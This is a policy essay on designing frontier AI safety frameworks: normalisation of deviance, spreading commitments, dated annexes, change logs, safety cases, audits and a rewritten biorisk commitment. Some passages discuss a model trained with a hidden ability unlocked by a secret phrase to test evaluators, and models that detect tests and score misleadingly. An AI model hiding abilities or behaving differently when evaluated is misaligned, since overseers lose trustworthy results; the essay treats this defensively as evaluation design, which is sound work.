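Companies can copy one another's lapses as well as their precautions. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. Normalisation of deviance occurs when people break a safety rule repeatedly without disaster until the breach seems normal. Engineers had documented damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that the cold might make the seals fail. By then they had to prove that the flight was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. The launch went ahead, and all seven astronauts died.

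Barkett and colleagues identify four causes and also see all of them in AI development. Pressure to deliver makes caution harder to defend, and a run of successes looks like proof of safety. Warnings get lost between departments. Overseers grow too close to the companies they oversee, as when Boeing's own employees did much of the official safety certification of the 737 MAX.

AI also has no mature standard against which to notice a decline, so the leading companies' practices become the baseline. If a successful developer drops a precaution and nothing goes wrong, its rivals can reasonably conclude that they don't need it either. The firms in Almirall and colleagues' simulation copied successful neighbours without knowing why those neighbours had succeeded, and the same habit among AI developers could spread carelessness.

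The promises to pause may be an example. Zhu compares two versions of Anthropic's. In the first, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In the later one, it said that if it could not introduce the required safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Three rivals have since weakened their own promises. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's later retreat had undermined frameworks throughout the industry, but the order of events doesn't prove that the others were following Anthropic.

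Barkett and colleagues accept that such revisions could also reflect learning. They chose three disasters with unusually full records, so their cases show how standards can slip but not how often slipping leads to an accident. They also note that AI developers discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

They propose a way to tell the two explanations apart. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety evidence, and if standards are slipping, the revisions should follow competitors' moves. Anthropic's less frequent but more thorough testing looks like learning. The clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival lacks them fit slipping standards better, since they depend on what competitors do. However, companies wrote those clauses openly and explained why, whereas the managers at NASA sincerely believed that the launch was safe. Competition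 can therefore lower standards even when everyone involved can see it happening.

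## How should frontier safety frameworks be designed so that their content spreads?

Twelve companies copied the outline of a frontier safety framework, but few copied one another's best commitments. This is partly because they compete, which better drafting can't change, and partly because of how they write these documents. Any company can copy the sentence "we will test for biological risks", but that doesn't explain how to run the tests, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone has run them properly.

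Seven changes could help more of the frameworks' content spread. They are based on the history of internet standards and on how existing frameworks have fared, but nobody has tried all seven together.

### 1. Separate useful practices from costly restraint

Companies copy useful practices much more readily than promises of restraint that would hurt their business. Most frameworks mix the two, so readers can't tell which promises companies are likely to keep under competition. A company could put them in separate parts of its framework and name the law, contract or agreement that would make it keep each promise of restraint.

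Anthropic's current policy partly does this by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, protecting model weights against very capable attackers is now one of the recommendations. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement them is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

Splitting a framework has a drawback even for an honest company, because an unconditional promise puts more pressure on its staff. A less honest company could move every demanding measure into the second part and say that others are responsible for it. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more on its own without sacrificing much, for example by committing to minimum staffing for its safety goals or to board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability. They also argue that if competition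 is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

### 2. Publish procedures that others can run

Free software helped TCP/IP spread, and Let's Encrypt did the same for HTTPS. A developer that wants others to adopt its safety test should likewise publish the code, sample questions with graded answers, and a conformance test that shows whether others are running the safety test correctly.

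In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) have done part of this for reports on chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society, and published a reporting standard with model examples and a three-page template. Developers can fill in the template. Readers can use the standard to check whether a report gives enough detail to judge the tests, though a complete report may still describe poor tests.

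A conformance test for evaluation procedures could use a model with a known hidden ability. For example, someone could train a small model to answer difficult but harmless chemistry questions correctly only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Evaluators who don't know the phrase would then try to find out how much chemistry the model knows, perhaps by training it briefly on a few correct answers. If they conclude that it knows very little, nobody should rely on their procedure to find a dangerous ability.

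Real questions about weapons could help an attacker, and models might train on them, so developers would have to keep most of them private and publish harmless substitutes. Somebody would also have to maintain the code. A more serious worry is that companies using the same test will all miss the same dangers. Each developer should therefore keep some tests of its own, even though those results will be harder to compare.

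### 3. Keep a stable core and dated annexes

Some parts of a framework should rarely change, such as the risks it covers, who decides on a release and what the company does after a bad test result. Its testing methods, however, may be out of date within months. If both are in one document, readers struggle to tell whether a revision improves a test or weakens a commitment. The company could keep its commitments in a short core document and put its methods in annexes, each with a date and version number.

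Old versions of a framework should stay online unchanged. The IETF does not edit an RFC after publication, and gives any replacement a new number. By contrast, Zhu found nine cases in which companies changed a framework file without changing its web address or version label, and two of those edits were material.

Several companies could also share an annex listing precursory capabilities, the smaller abilities a model must have before it can do something catastrophic. Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, proposes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that frameworks refer to such a list. He argues that current thresholds are too vague, since observers can reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon means. For a cyberattack, the list might include finding an unknown flaw, writing a program to exploit it and moving through a network unnoticed. Companies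 would all test for the same abilities and get some warning before a model had the full set.

Under this proposal, the Frontier Model Forum could agree on a first version, which a body such as ISO or NIST would then refine. Pistillo accepts that experts may disagree about the steps and that an ISO standard usually takes about three years, but thinks the experts could start with the steps they agree on. A harder problem is that people can supply the skills a model lacks, so a model that can't move through a network may still be dangerous when used by someone who can.

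Annexes take work to maintain, and a company could weaken a promise by changing a number in an annex that few people read. The common list can be in an annex, but the core should specify which abilities trigger which safeguards.

### 4. List every changed commitment

Companies don't fully announce many of the changes they make to their frameworks, so Zhu proposes that the law require them to list every change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. Neither California law nor the EU Code requires this much detail.

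An entry can be short. For Anthropic's 2024 change to its testing schedule, it might read:

> Comprehensive tests: every three months → every six months. Direction: weaker. Reason: staff were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

A marked-up copy is useful too, but readers still have to work out which edits matter. Zhu traced one marked-up revision in full and found that the markings showed all five material changes but left the direction of two unclear.

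A public list of weakened promises would take little staff time, but it might produce embarrassing headlines. Karnofsky complains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people see any loosening of a framework as dishonorable instead of judging the change on its merits. If he is right, the list could make companies slower to correct a bad rule, or less willing to promise anything specific. But people can't judge a change they don't know about. Companies may also call a weakening a clarification, so each entry should include the old and new wording.

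### 5. Ask for experience at two developers

Before AI developers call a practice a common standard, they could apply the W3C's test of two independent implementations. Two developers would separately follow the written procedure, ideally on the same downloadable model, and compare results. If the results were very different, the text would need more work.

The rule would be easy to abuse because there are so few frontier developers. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up their planned Standards Authority, any two of them could approve a practice that suited all three. At least one of the two approving companies should therefore be one that did not help write the procedure.

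Waiting for experience makes sense for what Roberts and Ziosi call trailing-edge questions, but it could be disastrous when a new danger appears suddenly. For urgent dangers, one developer's experience should be enough for a provisional standard. The standard could lapse after six months, as an Internet-Draft does, unless a second developer has tried it by then. Companies have a reason to say that nothing is urgent, so a government body such as CAISI should also be able to invoke this exception. It might use that power too often, but the expiry date would limit the damage.

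### 6. Let laws refer to a practice that someone maintains

Legislators who write a technical rule into a statute have to amend the statute whenever the rule goes out of date. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says the value of SB 53 depends partly on whether California keeps its definition of a frontier model up to date. The problem grows as states copy one another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists laws or bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. If all five states copied the same testing procedure into law, five legislatures would have to correct each mistake in it.

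A law could instead state the aim and refer to a procedure that specialists maintain. Nottingham suggests putting a separate group between the legislators and the specialists. It would decide which existing technology meets the policy's aim, but would not set policy or technical standards. The European Commission has proposed a forum of this kind for internet security standards. For AI, legislators could require tests for biological risks, specialists could write the tests, and a public forum could decide which version satisfies the law.

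The law also has to say who may update the reference. Automatically accepting every new version would let a private group change people's legal duties without asking anyone, but a permanent reference to one version will go out of date. A reasonable compromise is to name a dated version and let a public agency adopt a later one after inviting comments. This would cause some delay, and the agency would need staff who understand the tests.

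Developers would probably write much of the procedure themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants a federal agency to make best practices compulsory, agrees that developers' expertise should inform federal rules. But it insists that those who might benefit from weak oversight must not write the rules that bind them. A public agency with the power to reject a weak version would answer part of this objection, provided that it doesn't depend on developers for all its information.

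### 7. Make the safe setting the default

Hosting companies turned on HTTPS for many sites without the owners having to do anything. The maintainers of evaluation software could spread good practices through default settings too. By default, their software could save complete logs, run each task several times and flag suspected cheating. Software for running agents could start them without internet access and require a person's approval before an agent deletes anything.

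These settings use computing power and time, and people who find them annoying will switch them off. The software should record when they do, so that anyone reading the results can see it. Defaults also give a few maintainers a lot of influence over people who may never think about the settings, so maintainers should publish their reasons for each default. This influence is a weak argument against safe defaults, since software has to start with some setting. A bigger limitation is that the largest developers often build their own tools, so defaults will mainly help smaller organisations.

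### Safety cases and audits

Some researchers want frameworks to require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Existing frameworks contain a simple version of the argument, that a model is safe because it can't do certain dangerous things. Pistillo wants companies to write the argument out at least before further development, before internal use and before release. If the argument proved weak, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards and, eventually, stop until it had a better argument.

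Feakins and colleagues think most safety cases for frontier AI start too late because they rely on tests of a finished model. Engineers consider an aircraft safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its design as well as its test results. An argument written just before release can easily become "paper safety", a document that only confirms what the company already wanted to do. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning good safety cases into fixed rules, because each case should fit its own system and setting. A standard template could therefore spread quickly and still encourage the box-ticking they warn against.

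It is also unclear whether anyone can write a convincing safety case for a very capable model. Pistillo cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that frontier companies have less than a 20% chance of producing high-assurance safety cases and are unlikely to pause if they fail. Pistillo proposes starting with a duty to write the safety case and gradually adding a duty to stop.

Someone outside the company has to check the argument. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review of its procedures but not of their results, so an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had run its tests on time without judging whether the tests were any good. OpenAI promised outside tests of its safeguards but no audit of whether it followed its framework. Some frameworks have since become more complete, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds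 that they sometimes still lack genuinely independent audits and clear authority for making decisions.

Anthropic says it limits external review because there are no well-established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to use such organisations would encourage people to set them up. This is another bootstrapping problem, and governments could help solve it. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reports that in August 2026 California's legislature passed a bill to create a role for independent verification organisations and sent it to the governor. Interest in compulsory audits is also growing, although News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) notes that lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

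Governments could also assess developers themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of one developer's policy proposals, argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry, because there are only about five frontier developers. It also argues that developers need to be legally liable for severe harm, because otherwise breaching their other duties would have few consequences.

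### One commitment, rewritten

A typical vague promise reads, "Before releasing a frontier model, we will carry out appropriate evaluations for dangerous biological capabilities and apply mitigations as needed." A company could keep this promise by asking the model ten questions the day before release. The table shows a more useful version. Its threshold is close to Anthropic's, but the numbers are illustrative.

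| Part | Rewritten commitment | How it could spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | We will test every frontier model before release and every six months while we offer it. The threshold is whether it would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make and use a catastrophic biological weapon. | Copying |
| **Method** | We will start with written questions and longer tasks that experts mark. If the model does at least as well as biology students, we will hold a trial in which untrained people attempt harmless laboratory tasks, half with the model and half with only the internet. Annex 1 gives the details. | Copying, with help for small developers |
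| **Effort** | We will test a version that does not refuse requests, using our best tools. We will keep doubling the number of attempts until this raises the score by less than two percentage points. | Shared tools, with outside checks |
| **Report** | We will publish the results in the STREAM format at release and list any planned test we did not run. The government and an outside reviewer will get the sensitive details. | Copying and public comparison |
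| **Decision** | If we hold the trial, we will treat the threshold as reached unless the results rule out an increase of ten percentage points or more in the success rate. We will then not offer the model until the safeguards in Annex 2 work and an outside reviewer has tried to break them. | A mandate |
| **Changes** | Within 30 days of any change, we will publish the old and new wording, the direction and the reason. Old versions will stay online. | Copying or a cheap legal duty |

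The decision rule matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 12 of 40 people succeed with the model (30%) and 8 of 40 succeed without it (20%). The difference is ten percentage points, but the groups are small. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the result reasonably well, is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 40) = 0.10 ± 0.19

The true effect could therefore be anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 29. The model may have made no difference, or it may have more than doubled the success rate. Under the vague promise, the company could call the trial inconclusive and release the model, whereas the rewritten promise requires it to add the safeguards first.

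This precision requires a large, expensive trial. If the model made no difference and both groups succeeded 20% of the time, the company would still need about 125 people in each group to rule out an increase of ten percentage points. Better models may also come out before a trial ends, as happened to Anthropic. Small developers could run the written tests on their own but would probably have to share the cost of a trial or rely on one run by a government.

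A developer could adopt the trigger, the report and the list of changes without waiting for anyone else. It could adopt the rule on testing effort this way too, but it would have a reason to cheat, because a less thorough test tends to give a lower score, which makes release easier. An auditor would need to see the logs to check how thoroughly the developer had tested.

The decision most needs a mandate, because delaying a model is costly. A law could impose the same condition on every developer whose model reaches the threshold. It could also give reviewers a right of access, so that the company couldn't decide what they see.

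For cyberattacks, the company could keep the same structure and replace Annex 1. Evaluators could have an agent attack a copy of a well-protected network and count how many machines it takes over. They would get results much sooner than from a laboratory trial, but would have to update the network often as defences improved.

### Poor tests and familiar ones

A detailed commitment can do harm if the details are wrong. Karnofsky gives an example from Anthropic, whose old policy led its security staff to focus on preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. He thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected less exciting work that would have better protected it against many kinds of attack. If a law had required every developer to adopt the same priorities, all of them might have neglected that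 work.

Williams and Freund also warn the industry against settling too early on one approach. Each method in an annex should therefore have an expiry date, perhaps a year away. To renew a method, its maintainers would have to show that it still distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. If a regulator forgot to renew a good method, its expiry would leave a gap, so the old version should stay in force, with a public warning that it is out of date, until a replacement is ready.

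A good test can also stop working because companies learn to pass it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI developer can get a misleading result unintentionally, for example if a model was trained on the published questions or detects that it is being tested.

Outsiders can make this harder by changing the questions regularly and running some tests without notice. They should still keep a small set of questions the same so that people can compare this year's models with last year's. These measures don't help much if a model can recognise almost any test, so companies also need to monitor their models in real use.

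### Flexible or precise?

California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, and *Trust but Verify* expects early choices like this to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. People who work on frameworks disagree about the right level of detail, partly because they want frameworks to do different things.

Karnofsky, who helped develop the original idea with METR, makes the fullest case for flexibility. He wanted frameworks to push companies to work on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never a core goal. A company that commits to the wrong measure may waste its safety staff's time or meet the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose. Burdensome rules that achieve little can also turn people against safety work. He therefore looks for the greatest reduction in risk for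 each unit of "business pain".

His own evidence partly supports precision, however. Building Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse under the old policy required many teams with other priorities to work together, and he says a clear common goal helped them do so. The policy's requirements for more advanced models were "daunting and abstract", and staff no longer showed the same urgency. This suggests that precise commitments work better for the next generation of models, where a company has some idea of what it will face, than for models several generations away.

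Critics of flexibility doubt that companies will use it well. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* finds that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause as a question of trust. Flexible wording is also hard to enforce. ARI notes that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so California has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

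Stelling and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by distinguishing two uses of a framework. A company needs room to experiment when it uses a framework to improve its own methods, while regulators and the public need promises they can check in order to hold the company to account. Most frameworks suit the first use better, although the laws are increasingly written for the second.

Both uses are possible if the law is precise about some duties and flexible about others. It can require every developer to test, report, admit auditors and list its changes, while the dated annexes leave room for better methods. Karnofsky's objections apply mainly to fixed safeguards and much less to these duties. The duties would also produce the evidence companies need to improve their safeguards.

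People would still disagree about what to do when the evidence is unclear, as in the trial with 40 people in each group. The rewritten commitment requires the company to show that the risk is low before it goes ahead. Karnofsky doesn't think one company should slow down alone in such a case, because its rivals would carry on and policymakers might see the slowdown as a false alarm. His argument is much weaker against a law that also binds the rivals.
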